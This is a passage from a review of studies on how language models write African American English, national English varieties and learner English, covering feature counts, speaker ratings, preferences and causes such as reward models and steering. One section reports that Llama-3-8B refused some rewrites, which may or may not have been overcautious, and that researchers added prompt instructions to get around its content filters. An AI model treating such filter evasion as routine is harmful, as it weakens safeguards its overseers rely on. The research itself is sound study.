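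Gupta and colleagues also had language models compare GPT-4o's rewrites with Multi-VALUE's. The models chose GPT-4o's in every dialect and on every test, by 74% to 26% in the closest case. Multi-VALUE's rewrites include sentences like "Look places full parking lots", so this isn't a demanding comparison. The native speakers' ratings are much better evidence.

Those ratings have limits. Many of the texts were maths problems, logic puzzles or coding instructions, which rarely call for the grammar of everyday speech. Speakers can also find each sentence natural even if the collection as a whole uses one dialect feature far too often and another not at all. The researchers discarded rewrites that shared too much wording with the original because they wanted a hard test for other models. The collection therefore leaves out cases where GPT-4o hardly changed the text, which is a common way for dialect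 requests to fail.

A weaker model can make the opposite mistake and change too much. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Ng and colleagues, 2024) used Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, to rewrite sentences from online forums in African American, British, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean styles. For the African American version, the model turned "I would put it back in after the procedure" into "Ah'ma put it back in, fo sho, after dat procedure, ya hear me?" and added a complaint about having no time for mess.

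Nearly all the changes in that opening are respelled pronunciations and catchphrases, and the complaint isn't in the original. A British rewrite of another sentence opens with "Blimey, mate" and mentions "young whippersnappers". Malik and colleagues, who describe themselves as native speakers of the dialects, checked random samples and concluded that the rewrites didn't add to or alter the meaning, but the examples they print make that hard to accept.

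### Writing freely in AAE

The best numbers on free writing come from Dunlap and McCoy (2026). *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* compares Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-27B and GPT-4o-mini with two collections of African American English (AAE) produced by people. One consists of transcripts of 272 interviews with speakers born between 1890 and 2005, mostly from cities in the eastern and southern United States. The other is a sample of 110,000 tweets, mainly from 2013, by people whose vocabulary suggested that they used AAE.

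Each model wrote 1,000 interviews and was supposed to supply about 187,500 tweets. Dunlap and McCoy then used programs to find seven grammatical features. The table shows how many sentences per 10,000 had each feature, for people and for two of the models.

| Feature | Interviews: people | Interviews: Llama | Interviews: GPT-4o-mini | Tweets: people | Tweets: Llama | Tweets: GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
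| Multiple negation ("don't never have no problems") | 515 | 231 | 23 | 250 | 267 | 205 |
| Missing "to be" ("she fun") | 355 | 291 | 633 | 255 | 254 | 255 |
| "Ain't" | 85 | 159 | 0.7 | 242 | 881 | 116 |
| Habitual "be" ("he be doing too much") | 30 | 14 | 11 | 44 | 4 | 88 |
| Two modal verbs ("might can") | 26 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| "Done" for a completed action ("I done lost my wallet") | 11 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 14 | 66 | 3.3 |
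| Double comparative ("more happier") | 3.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Gemma's pattern differed from those of the other models. Its interviews used "ain't" three times as often as the real ones, and multiple negation a little over a third as often. Its tweets used habitual "be" at close to the human rate (36 against 44) and "done" at the human rate, but had far too little multiple negation (72 against 250).

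Dunlap and McCoy conclude that models generally underuse the grammar of AAE. This mostly holds in the interviews, and the true shortfall may be larger than the table suggests, because the models wrote longer sentences, each with more room for a feature. The average sentence had about 60 characters in the real interviews, 68 for Gemma and 73 for Llama.

But the interview prompt told the model to be an African American man or woman from a given city and to speak naturally, without asking for AAE. Nearly standard English may be a reasonable response to that prompt, since many African Americans would speak that way in an interview. Only the tweet prompt named the dialect, so the tweets are the better test of whether a model can write in AAE on request.

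There the models did not consistently use dialect features less than people did. Llama used "ain't" more than three times as often as people and "done" almost five times as often, but habitual "be" only a tenth as often. GPT-4o-mini used habitual "be" twice as often as people, although it had used it less than they did in the interviews. A model's low count in one setting therefore doesn't mean that it can't use the feature. Double modals and double comparatives were the only features that all three models used less than people in both settings.

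### The right number in the wrong places

Llama and GPT-4o-mini dropped "to be" in tweets at almost exactly the human rate, but not always after the same subjects. Dunlap and McCoy took the ten subjects that people used most often with each of four features and looked for the same combinations in the models' texts. By their count, neither model ever dropped "to be" after "he" or "she", in tweets or interviews, so neither produced the textbook case, "she fun".

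In its interviews, GPT-4o-mini dropped the verb about three times as often as people did after "it" and about four times as often after "that". Gemma misplaced "ain't" in a similar way. Real interviewees used the word with "he", "she", "we", "they" and "I". Gemma never used it after "he" or "she", but used it after "it" about eight times as often as the interviewees did. This would fit a model that has learned a few set phrases more than a general rule, although the counts can't prove it.

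These figures depend on the programs that found the features, and the programs are less reliable than they seem. Dunlap and McCoy tested them on about 500 sentences marked by hand and report an accuracy of at least 96% for every feature. But "to be" is missing from fewer than 4% of the interview sentences, so a program that never detected its absence would also be about 96% accurate. A sample of 500 sentences would probably contain no double comparatives.

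The program also seems to produce some false positives. The list of subjects that come before a missing "to be" includes "me" and "him", which are hardly ever subjects. The program probably counts a phrase such as "made me happy" as "me happy" with the verb left out. Both Llama and GPT-4o-mini had more of these "me" cases in their tweets than people did, so part of their apparent match with human writers may be a counting error. The large gaps, such as GPT-4o-mini's near total lack of "ain't" in interviews, are much more reliable, because "ain't" is easy to find.

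The models also had to invent a life for each interviewee from only a gender and a city. Dunlap and McCoy read ten interviews from each model and often found absent fathers, gangs, poverty and an escape through basketball or the army. Pride in Black history and mentoring young people also came up. The invented interviews were more cheerful than the real ones, especially those from GPT-4o-mini, and many told similar stories. Naming a group of people in the prompt, rather than a dialect, seems to lead models to write a stock life story. The tweets, for which the prompt suggested topics such as music, sport and friends, mostly avoided this.

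### Choosing a reply in a conversation

Oh and colleagues studied conversation in nine national varieties of English: American, Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish. AAE isn't one of them. Their collection, first called MDial and later DialectLLM, began with chats that language models wrote in standard American English around words that vary from country to country. A model then changed the vocabulary and spelling, and added grammatical features one at a time under rules that native linguists had checked.

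In the main test, a model is given the conversation so far and picks the next reply from several candidates, each in a different variety. For an Australian user planning a road trip, the right reply might mention "car parks" and "travellers", while an American one has "parking lots" and "travelers". Many short replies would suit more than one country, so the researchers tracked every change and made sure only one candidate was correct.

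The best of the 17 models, including Claude Opus 4.1 (since replaced by newer versions), got about 70% right. They did similarly well at naming the variety of English used in a whole conversation. On that task, Claude Opus 4.1 recognised Canadian English only 33% of the time and called it American almost as often. Small models heavily favoured "American" or "British" as answers. On the conversations with the most dialect grammar, every model with fewer than 8 billion parameters did worse than a program that always answers "British".

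Choosing a reply is easier than writing one because the candidates already contain the features, just as recognising a Russian speaker's essay is easier than writing one. A model can rule out the American reply from a single "-ise" spelling, without knowing any grammar. The prompt that Oh and colleagues print also names the variety at the start, so a wrong choice suggests that the model doesn't know which features belong to that variety.

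The test is also easy to train for. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, scored around 30% on the shortest conversations before training and 93% after training on a tenth of the available examples. The same process produced the training and test conversations, so the model may have partly learned patterns specific to that process. The gain was smaller on real texts from six countries, where training raised the share of varieties that Qwen named correctly from 39% to 58%.

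### Why a model is a poor judge of dialect

Oh and colleagues also tested open-ended writing. They asked each model to write the next reply in a stated variety and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge its spelling, vocabulary and grammar separately. Larger models usually beat smaller ones from the same family, and the Claude and Gemma models did best overall. All the models did worse on grammar than on spelling or vocabulary. The researchers treat these scores as a rough ranking of models, preferably within one family, and not as a measure of how well any model writes a dialect.

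Their two reasons are that language models know too little about dialects and that they make mistakes even on simple yes-or-no questions. Oh and colleagues often saw both problems while building their collection, when models used "aubergine" instead of "eggplant" for Australian English, "organise" instead of "organize" for Canadian English, and British spelling for Philippine English, which follows American spelling.

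The scoring could also reward models that rarely attempted the dialect. The judge could abstain when a reply had no words or forms that differ between varieties, and the researchers left those replies out of the score. A model that wrote 90 neutral replies and ten correct Scottish ones would therefore score 100%, while one that attempted Scottish English in all 100 and got 85 right would score 85%. The judge also abstained when small models produced nonsense or answered in Tagalog instead of Philippine English, which gave those models a slight advantage. The judge was itself a Claude model, so the high scores of other Claude models need an outside check.

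EnDive had a similar weakness, because GPT-4o scored the fluency of its own rewrites. It gave the AAE versions of two tests an average of 6.83 out of 7. The native speakers' high ratings are the only reason to believe that score.

A model that judges AAE may be biased against the dialect as well as unfamiliar with it. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compared how 19 models rated texts in AAE and Standard English. All 19 rated the AAE texts as less professional and their writers as less educated, and 18 rated the texts as more toxic. The models didn't rate the accuracy of the AAE, so these results don't show that they would misjudge it. But a model biased against a dialect's features could easily prefer an imitation with fewer of them, and would then reward the toned-down AAE that Dunlap and McCoy found in the interviews.

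### Refusals and disclaimers

A model may also refuse the request. Llama-3-8B refused 372 of the 15,000 rewrites that Malik and colleagues requested (about 2.5%), responding that it could not produce discriminatory or offensive content.

This figure can't be read as the refusal rate for dialect, because the sentences came from a collection for research on hate speech and a fifth of them were hateful. Malik and colleagues don't break the refusals down, so the dialect may have had nothing to do with them. If every refusal had concerned a hateful sentence, Llama would have refused about 12% of those and none of the harmless ones. The prompt also included instructions for getting around the model's content filters, because Llama had at first resisted the task. Without those instructions, Llama would probably have refused more often.

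Dunlap and McCoy prompted the models about ordinary life and told them to return only the interview or the tweets, without notes or explanations, which would suppress any disclaimer about stereotypes. Llama's tweets came to only 39,317 sentences after cleaning, far fewer than the number of tweets requested, while GPT-4o-mini's came to 177,797. Dunlap and McCoy don't explain the difference. Llama may have refused some requests, repeated itself, or stopped long before the 250 tweets requested in each prompt.

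## How do speakers of the dialect judge the result, and do they want it?

Black Americans who read model-written African American English (AAE) without knowing its source have rated it at least as convincing as the words of real speakers. But in other studies, AAE speakers have preferred chatbots that answer them in Standard English. People can find an imitation accurate and still not want it from a chatbot, so accuracy and preference need separate evidence.

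### Rated above the real thing

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, recruited 228 Black Americans to judge short texts. Each rater read the start of a passage and then a highlighted continuation, without being told whether it came from the original speaker or a model. The passages came from interviews with AAE speakers, a collection of AAE tweets, and public radio interviews in Standard English. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral wrote the model continuations.

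The raters marked how much they agreed with six statements, and the researchers converted their answers to a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The table gives the averages for five of the statements, each based on about 120 ratings.

| Continuation | Coherent | Has AAE features | A Black American would say it | Makes fun of Black speech | Would offend me from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
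| Interviews: people | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.39 | −0.88 | −0.78 |
| Interviews: GPT-4o mini | 0.80 | 1.18 | 1.01 | −0.57 | −0.86 |
| Interviews: Llama 3 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.53 |
| Interviews: Mixtral | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.85 | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Tweets: people | 0.04 | −0.57 | −0.30 | −0.79 | −0.96 |
| Tweets: GPT-4o mini | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.79 | −0.57 | −0.57 |
| Tweets: Llama 3 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.07 |
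| Tweets: Mixtral | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.37 | −0.20 | −0.55 |
| Public radio: people | 0.99 | −0.55 | 0.15 | −1.47 | −1.48 |

All three models scored higher than the real speakers for AAE features in both interviews and tweets. The difference was statistically significant in five of the six comparisons.

The scores for the human texts are suspiciously low, though. Real tweets from an AAE collection scored −0.57 for AAE features, about the same as public radio, and raters thought the radio speech sounded more like something a Black American would say than the tweets did. They were probably reacting to fragments, since half a tweet gives a reader little to judge, and the tweets' average coherence score was close to zero. The interview transcripts contained notes for things like laughter, which Sandoval and colleagues acknowledge may have seemed awkward. The models, by contrast, had up to 125 words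 to write something smooth. The ratings are therefore good evidence that the models' AAE was recognisable and plausible, but weak evidence that it was better than real AAE.

Speakers also rate converted sentences well. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, gave a model explicit rules for 11 grammatical features of AAE and told it to avoid phonetic spellings such as "dat". AAE speakers rated the converted sentences 7.97 out of 10 for realism, compared with 7.62 for sentences from an earlier method that relied on three examples and tended to respell words. The gap is small, but when speakers compared the two versions directly, they preferred the rule-based one about three times out of four. Scores out of 10 may therefore miss differences that speakers notice when they see both versions together. Zhou and colleagues report no realism score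 for sentences AAE speakers wrote themselves, so it's hard to know how good 7.97 is.

### High ratings and low counts

Models often used less of the dialect's grammar than people did, as described in the previous section. Raters can still find these models convincing, because they judge the impression a passage makes, and a few conspicuous markers can create that impression.

Suppose four people each speak one passage, and one of them uses eight AAE features while the other three use none. (The conversations De Timmerman and colleagues studied were similarly uneven, and they come from the same archive as Sandoval and colleagues' interviews.) A model writes four passages with one feature in each. The people used eight features in total and the model used four, so the model seems to underuse the dialect by half. But a rater who sees one passage at a time will find AAE in all four of the model's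 passages and in only one of the human ones, so the model will probably get the higher average rating.

Raters also respond to things that a count of grammatical features leaves out, such as spelling and stock phrases. One of GPT-4o mini's continuations spells words as they are pronounced ("gon'", "lookin'" and "tryna"), and Llama and Mixtral both used "you feel me" or a variant of it. A passage with several of these can sound strongly like AAE to a reader even if its grammar is mostly standard.

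The prompts also matter. Sandoval and colleagues named the dialect and gave the models two to five real examples of it, while Dunlap and McCoy's interview prompt never asked for AAE. When Sandoval and colleagues tried the instruction without examples, all three models gave responses that ignored it, refused it or didn't fit the conversation. The high ratings show what these models could do with examples, and a user who types a one-line request may get something much weaker.

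### When more dialect sounds worse

In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each rewrite a chatbot's lines in African American English (AAE) at low, medium and high strength. The lines came from 100 written dialogues in which the chatbot acts as, for example, a doctor, a teacher or a shop assistant. The study measured the dialect features in the rewrites, and 12 students who regularly use AAE rated them.

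Raters scored the Standard English chatbot highest on every conversational quality, with especially large leads on trustworthiness and suitability for its role. The AAE chatbots' ratings generally fell as the dialect got stronger. The strongest versions differed from the milder ones mainly in respelling words to show pronunciation, which they did more than three times per turn on average. Finch and colleagues think the respelling made the dialect seem exaggerated and offensive. The raters also commented that most of the models sounded like a young man, although the prompts had asked for a middle-aged African American woman.

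With only 12 raters, all university students, the exact scores don't mean much, but the result fits a pattern in Sandoval and colleagues' table. For most of the model texts, raters on the whole disagreed that the text made fun of Black speech, giving scores below zero. But in all six comparisons, they disagreed less than they did for the human text. Only Llama's tweets differed significantly from the human ones, and Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models' AAE was in general neither mocking nor offensive. I would not take the other five comparisons as evidence of no difference, because a sample of 120 ratings can easily fail to confirm a real difference of moderate size.

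An average can also hide a few very bad cases. Sandoval and colleagues print three continuations that drew the strongest possible agreement that the text was mocking or offensive. Mixtral's passage about doing well at school is full of respellings such as "tuh", "mah" and "dat". Llama's has few respellings, but it turns a conversation about a rental house and a school into a speech about tough neighbourhoods, struggle and building an empire. GPT-4o mini's praises a school's teachers and after-school programmes, and the reason it gave offence is less obvious. The first two show that a model can caricature speakers through spelling or through the life it invents for them.

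Earlier models had this problem too. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 informal letters and messages in ten varieties of English. GPT-3.5's default replies kept 78% of the distinctive features of Standard American English but only 3% of those of African American English. Native speakers of each variety rated the replies. They judged the default replies to the eight less prestigious varieties 19% worse for stereotyping and 25% worse for demeaning content than the replies to standard American and British English.

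When asked to match the letter's style and tone, GPT-3.5 produced replies that showed more stereotyping and less understanding of the letter than its ordinary replies did. GPT-4's imitations were warmer and showed better understanding than GPT-3.5's, but they also showed 18% more stereotyping. Fleisig and colleagues didn't include ordinary replies from GPT-4, so their design can't separate the effect of imitation in GPT-4 from the effect of changing models. Their prompt didn't name a dialect, so the models had to infer from the letter what to imitate.

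*Should AI Mimic People?* (Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which ChatGPT's text fits a stereotype of the writer better than it fits the writer's own draft. The researchers asked 13 Black Americans to write some gossip as if texting their best friend, then told ChatGPT to continue the story in the same tone and vernacular. One participant's draft relied on texting habits such as "sus", "wtf" and stretched-out words in capitals. The draft had no "ain't", but ChatGPT's continuation had three, along with "the 411" and "stay woke".

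### What people say they want

Participants in those sessions complained about tools that changed their wording and about tools that imitated their style. Several said that autocorrect changed their slang when they texted friends, and one expected "on fleek" (slang for "exactly right") to come out as "flake". She concluded that such tools weren't built for Black users. But when ChatGPT tried to use their style, another participant compared the result to 1970s films with Black characters and called it "almost disrespectful". A third said it didn't sound like her but gave it an "A for effort". Two others thought AAE would be a welcome addition. Basoah and colleagues recruited partly through the lead researcher's own social media and group chats, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of reactions than of how common each one is.

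Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans which variety of English they wanted from language technology in situations such as using an AI assistant at work or at home, dealing with a customer service bot, completing emails and text messages, and learning from an on-screen tutor. For each situation, participants could choose Standard English always, African American English always, automatic matching to the user, a setting they control, or no preference.

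Most answers favoured either Standard English or a setting the user controls. Respondents preferred Standard English for email and were more accepting of automatic matching in text messages. This is fairly clear evidence that they don't want a chatbot to decide on its own to use AAE. It is weaker evidence of how many people want AAE, because someone can want the setting without planning to use it.

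Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, tested behaviour as well as opinions. They showed 498 AAE speakers two short videos and asked hard questions about details such as the colour of a watch. An agent offered help in Standard English for one video and in AAE for the other, using phrases that GPT-4 had written in advance. In an earlier check, at least four out of five people had identified the AAE phrases as AAE. Participants could accept the agent's response or work out the answer themselves. They never saw the agent's answer, so they had little to base their choice on except how it talked.

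Participants relied on the Standard English agent more, trusted it more, and found it more satisfying and less frustrating. These differences were small, between 0.12 and 0.21 standard deviations. The preference was clearer, at 0.44, when participants had to choose one agent. But people don't seem to reject every informal chatbot. In a parallel version of the task, 487 speakers of Queer slang had no overall preference between slang and Standard English.

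Basoah and colleagues attribute the AAE speakers' preference for the Standard English agent mainly to the other agent's failure to use AAE naturally or respectfully, but the participants' comments only partly support that. The researchers labelled 3.4% of the comments as calling the AAE unnatural and 1.4% as calling it disrespectful. Far more comments praised the Standard English agent for being easy to understand (15.6%) or formal (11.6%). In another 8.8%, participants said the AAE agent resonated with them, and one felt its answers were "more like me talking". Most of these participants may simply have thought Standard English suited a factual quiz.

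The experiments share a weakness. In Finch and colleagues' dialogues, the researchers rewrote only the chatbot's lines, so it uses AAE with a person who writes in Standard English. The quiz questions in the video experiment were also in Standard English. Many AAE speakers would find it odd for a doctor or an assistant to switch into the dialect without a cue from them. We therefore learn little from these studies about users who write in AAE and would like a similar reply, and even less about users who explicitly ask for one.

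Judgments may also differ for speech. When Finch and colleagues gave their chatbot an African American voice, eight raters liked it most when it used that voice with Standard English wording. They still rated that voice with a little AAE in the wording above a standard voice on warmth, similarity to themselves and willingness to use the chatbot. One plausible reason is that a voice can have an accent without the respellings that readers disliked.

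### The arguments for and against imitation

The simplest argument for offering AAE is fairness. Speakers of the standard variety get answers in their own variety without having to ask, while AAE speakers have to adapt. Sandoval and colleagues argue that AAE should be a well-integrated feature that people can turn on, and that the benefits of representation outweigh the risk of an occasional offensive output. Some evidence suggests that people like a chatbot that seems to belong to their group. *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (2024) cites a study by Liao and He of text chatbots for psychotherapy, in which African American participants preferred a chatbot of their own racial identity more strongly than any other racial group did. But that study was about identity, and a chatbot can present itself as Black while writing in Standard English.

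The preference for Standard English may partly result from discrimination. One participant in the video experiment said that the AAE agent sounded as if it didn't know "proper English", which repeats the old mistake of treating a dialect as a set of errors. If AAE speakers have learned that technology and serious business require Standard English, their ratings will reflect that. Finch and colleagues suggest that preferences could change as people get used to other kinds of chatbot. Even if they are right, it would be strange to override what AAE speakers say they want to free them from a prejudice against AAE.

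A better model could avoid some of what people object to as caricature, such as respelled words, outdated slang and invented hardship, but some people would still object. One participant interviewed by Basoah and colleagues said that AAE belonged to her community and that she couldn't identify with ChatGPT in that way. In the video experiment, another person disliked the idea of AI using AAE, especially if someone who isn't Black had programmed it. In reporting that experiment, Basoah and colleagues argue that a model can't honestly claim the identity that goes with the dialect, which implies that a perfect imitation might be worse than a clumsy one.

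Both sides can agree that a chatbot should understand AAE. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 85.3% of social science questions correctly in Standard English but only 71.1% after the questions were converted to AAE. An assistant could close that gap and still reply in Standard English. In a study of national varieties of English, Oh and colleagues asked native linguists to mark which grammatical features people use and which a model should use in its replies. For some varieties, the linguists ruled out up to 90% of the features for the model. All agreed, for instance, that people often say "like" as a filler and that a model should not.

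Most of the complaints about being addressed in AAE don't apply to a novelist who wants a line of AAE dialogue, because the novelist has chosen the dialect and the words will belong to a character. The dialogue could still be a caricature, and readers who speak the dialect will be the ones to notice. The blind ratings of continuations are more relevant here than the ratings of chatbots. They suggest that a model can often produce a plausible passage, but that someone who knows the dialect should read it before it is published.

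### What about learners of English?

None of these studies asked learners of English how they feel about a model that imitates their mistakes. The closest evidence is a 2022 study by Obremski and others, which Finch and colleagues cite as showing that people formed negative impressions of chatbots with non-native accents designed to resemble their own.

We can't infer learners' reactions from the findings on AAE, because learners relate differently to the imitated language. AAE speakers may defend "she fun" as part of how their community talks, while many learners regard "I went to library" as a mistake they are trying to stop making. A learner who gets a reply full of dropped articles could reasonably think the chatbot is mocking them, and the reply would also be a bad example to learn from. In the teacher's exercise, however, the imitation is meant to help students find and correct common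 errors. Students might readily accept that, or they might resent a worksheet that labels its mistakes "Russian". A study could test this by giving Russian-speaking students the same exercise with and without the label.

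## Why does the style come out too weak or too tidy, and what helps?

The style comes out too weak or too tidy partly because a model can represent a style internally and still not write in it. Researchers have shown this for African American English (AAE) by changing the internal calculations of six models, which then kept to the dialect more often without further training. There is also direct evidence that training text can change a small model's errors, and that a requested level of difficulty fades over a conversation. The most familiar explanations, a shortage of dialect text and training that rewards tidy English, fit the results, but the evidence doesn't yet show how much of the problem they cause.

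### Rare forms lose to common ones

The style comes out too tidy partly because of how the program chooses among the words the model considers likely. The Russian speakers in Derkach and Alexopoulou's data left out "the" before singular nouns in about 18% of the places that need it. Suppose a model has learned this perfectly and gives "the" a probability of 82% in each of those places. If the program always picks the most probable word, the model will write "the" every time.

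A setting called temperature, written T, controls this choice. The program raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P_T(word) = P(word)^(1/T) / Σ P(w)^(1/T), summed over all possible words w

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are, and the model drops about 18% of the articles. At 0.5 it drops fewer than 5%, and at 0 it drops none. Researchers often set the temperature to 0 so that others can reproduce their results. This may make models look worse at imitation than they are in ordinary use.

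Luhtaru, Purason and colleagues (2024), in *To Err Is Human, but Llamas Can Learn It Too*, had a related problem when they asked GPT-3.5 to add mistakes to correct sentences in Estonian, German and Ukrainian. With two examples and a temperature of 0.1, some types of error never appeared. They then named the missing types, doubled the number of examples and raised the temperature to 1. Since they changed all three together, we can't tell how much the temperature contributed.

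### What the training text contains

The usual explanation for weak dialect is that training text contains too little of it. *DiaLLM*, for instance, attributes models' poor handling of dialects to large text collections that favour majority forms of a language. The kind of text may matter too, since a model can learn AAE from jokes, film scripts and novels in which writers perform the dialect for readers who don't speak it. Such text would explain the respellings and catchphrases in many imitations. But developers rarely publish their training text, so outsiders can't check how much of it is dialect or how much of that dialect is performed.

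The clearest test so far concerns learner English. Matta and colleagues trained a model called Dango on filtered Japanese text, and its pattern of errors was much closer to that of Japanese learners than the pattern of a matching model trained on unfiltered text. Changing the training text can therefore change the style, at least in a small model.

For dialects, *DiaLLM* describes an attempt to fill the gap by further training three small models on about 20 million word pieces from the International Corpus of English. The corpus contains speech and writing from many countries, and the training used 18 of its varieties. Afterwards, Qwen was better at telling whether a text was British, American or general English (61.3%, up from 56.4%), and Llama improved slightly, but Gemma's score fell from 59.4% to 35.1%. Qwen also lost 14 points on a general reasoning test, although later training restored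 them. These scores measure recognition, not writing, but they show that adding dialect text isn't a reliable fix by itself.

### Training that rewards standard English

After a model has learned to predict text, developers turn it into an assistant. They first train it on requests paired with good answers, which is called instruction tuning. They then adjust it toward the answers people prefer. People can't rate every answer, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings, and then train the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

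If a reward model scores an AAE answer lower than the same answer in Standard English, each round of training makes AAE a little less likely, perhaps even when a user asks for it. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire and others, 2025) reported biases against AAE in reward models, and *DiaLLM* cites it as evidence that these models steer output toward "White Mainstream English". But *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) lists *Rejected Dialects* as a study of reward scores, not generated text, so the link from biased scores to weak dialect is an inference. Researchers could test it by training two copies of one model with reward models that differ only in how they score AAE.

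The evidence against instruction tuning is weaker. The small instruction-following model that Matta and colleagues tested made hardly any errors, but it was only prompted, while a related model that came closer to the learners was trained on the English lessons. That training could account for the difference.

### When models drop the dialect in front of them

Models also return to Standard English when the preceding text is in AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used 17,479 tweets from accounts that probably belonged to AAE speakers. A Gemini model translated each tweet into Standard English. The researchers then split each version into an opening and a continuation, and measured which continuation six models favoured. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six favoured "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room".

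One measure was perplexity, which shows how unexpected a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(average surprisal per word piece)

All six models gave the standard continuations a lower perplexity, even after an AAE opening. In another test, the models chose between the two continuations. After an AAE opening, Microsoft's Phi-3 chose the AAE continuation least often, 30% of the time, and Gemma 3 chose it most often, 63% of the time. Only Gemma chose AAE in a clear majority of cases.

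The wording of the question didn't explain the models' preference for the standard continuation. When the researchers asked for the "most stylistically consistent" continuation, four of the six models still chose the standard one more than half the time, though Mistral only barely did.

Where the researchers cut the sentences mattered much more. When they cut every tweet in the middle, Phi-4, Phi-3's successor, chose the AAE option 60% of the time, up from 40%. They attribute the rise to missing or repeated words where an AAE opening meets a standard continuation, which can lead a model to reject the standard option regardless of dialect. They trust their probability scores more than the model's choices because the scores hardly changed with the cut.

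The two continuations behind those scores differ in more than dialect. The AAE ones are real tweets, with spellings such as "Im On Hold For less Then 1 Minute", while a language model wrote the standard ones. The six models may therefore favour clean spelling, or text by another model, as well as Standard English. The researchers also had Gemini translate the standard versions back into AAE, and using those translations as continuations would help to separate the effect of dialect from that of tidiness.

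Grammar also seems to matter. All six models preferred Standard English most strongly for tweets with features of sentence structure, especially multiple negation such as "ain't nobody". Models also used multiple negation too rarely in the interviews they wrote for Dunlap and McCoy, so it is a good feature to check in any imitation.

### Changing the model's internal calculations

The same researchers then tried to reduce the preference with a method called activation steering. A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers fed a model 7,000 pairs of AAE and standard openings and subtracted the numbers for each standard opening from those for its AAE partner. The average difference gives a direction, v, from Standard English toward AAE. While the model writes, the program adds some of that direction to the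 numbers h in a chosen layer:

h′ = h + βwv

Here β sets the overall strength and w is the layer's share of it. To choose the layers, the researchers added random noise to the AAE words in an opening, then put back the original values one layer at a time. They picked the four layers where this did the most to restore the model's preference for the AAE continuation.

The table shows the percentage of times each model chose the AAE continuation after an AAE opening. It covers 2,000 tweets that the researchers had set aside. "Extra training" means light fine-tuning on continuations that match the dialect of the opening.

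| Model | Unchanged | Four examples in the prompt | Extra training | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 32.6 | 42.5 | 42.7 | 56.9 |
| Phi-4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 45.1 | 58.3 |
| Mistral | 29.5 | 36.3 | 41.6 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8 | 51.6 | 50.9 | 66.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 42.9 | 48.4 | 51.8 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.3 | 48.1 | 53.7 | 65.4 |

(Gemma's 42.9% is far below the 63% it reached in the first test. The researchers say the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap of 20 points on tweets from one collection is still a reason to treat the exact percentages with caution.)

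Steering produced the largest gain in every model. After standard openings, it changed the models' choices by at most three points. It also improved free writing. Three AAE speakers compared steered and ordinary continuations of 200 tweets without knowing which was which. They judged the steered continuation a better match for the dialect 73% of the time and the ordinary one 10% of the time. All three belonged to the research team, so an outside panel would be more convincing.

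They also marked 35% of the unsteered continuations as exaggerated AAE, compared with 5% of the steered ones. Without steering, a model can evidently write one tweet in English that is too standard and exaggerate the dialect in the next. Steering seems to have made the dialect more consistent as well as stronger.

This is strong evidence that weak dialect in a model's writing doesn't always mean the model lacks the ability. The models already distinguished AAE from Standard English internally, and increasing that difference changed what they wrote. The experiment doesn't explain why the models write such standard English by default, since any of the causes above could be responsible. The preference for Standard English also wasn't confined to a few layers. In Phi-4, steering four random layers cut the score for favouring Standard English from 60.6 to 52.4, while steering the chosen four cut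 it to 48.2.

Too much steering does harm. At the highest strength, Phi-4 chose the standard continuation after a standard opening only 68% of the time, down from 89%. The method also requires access to a model's internal numbers, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have. The study doesn't show that steering works better than a good request for AAE, because its prompt without examples told the model to ignore dialect and judge only the meaning.

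### Copying a user without being asked

A chatbot could also pick up a style by adapting to the way its user writes. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) examined this with FABLE, a collection of 190,911 English versions of prompts that users originally wrote in Chinese.

Making the collection also tested whether a model could imitate a requested style. The researchers told a Qwen model to translate the prompts at set levels, from 1 to 4, of content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (mainly spelling and punctuation). Lower levels generally produced more errors, but the bottom level may still have been too tidy. Its instructions called for writing in which "grammar errors dominate and communication often breaks down", yet the printed example begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate", which is easy to follow.

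Thirty-four models then answered 5,000 of these prompts without being told to copy their style. Weak grammar or spelling in a prompt had little effect on the number of errors in the answer, so a user who writes learner English is unlikely to get it back without asking for it. But prompts with weaker vocabulary or organisation tended to get answers with the same weakness.

The evidence for this mirroring is weaker than the evidence for clean grammar. It comes from three models instead of 34, and from ratings by a language model whose scores correlated only moderately (0.47) with the levels of real learners. A vague prompt can also lead to a vague answer without any copying of style. Organisation overlapped so much with the other qualities that its separate effect is hard to estimate, and Zhou and colleagues left it out of several other analyses for this reason. The overlap may also explain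 the odd result that, after allowing for the other qualities, prompts with better grammar got answers with lower ratings.

Mirroring is another reason to change only the name of the language when comparing requests. If a researcher uses simple words to ask for a Russian speaker's English and elaborate words to ask for a German speaker's, the answers may differ because of the wording alone.

### Instructions that fade

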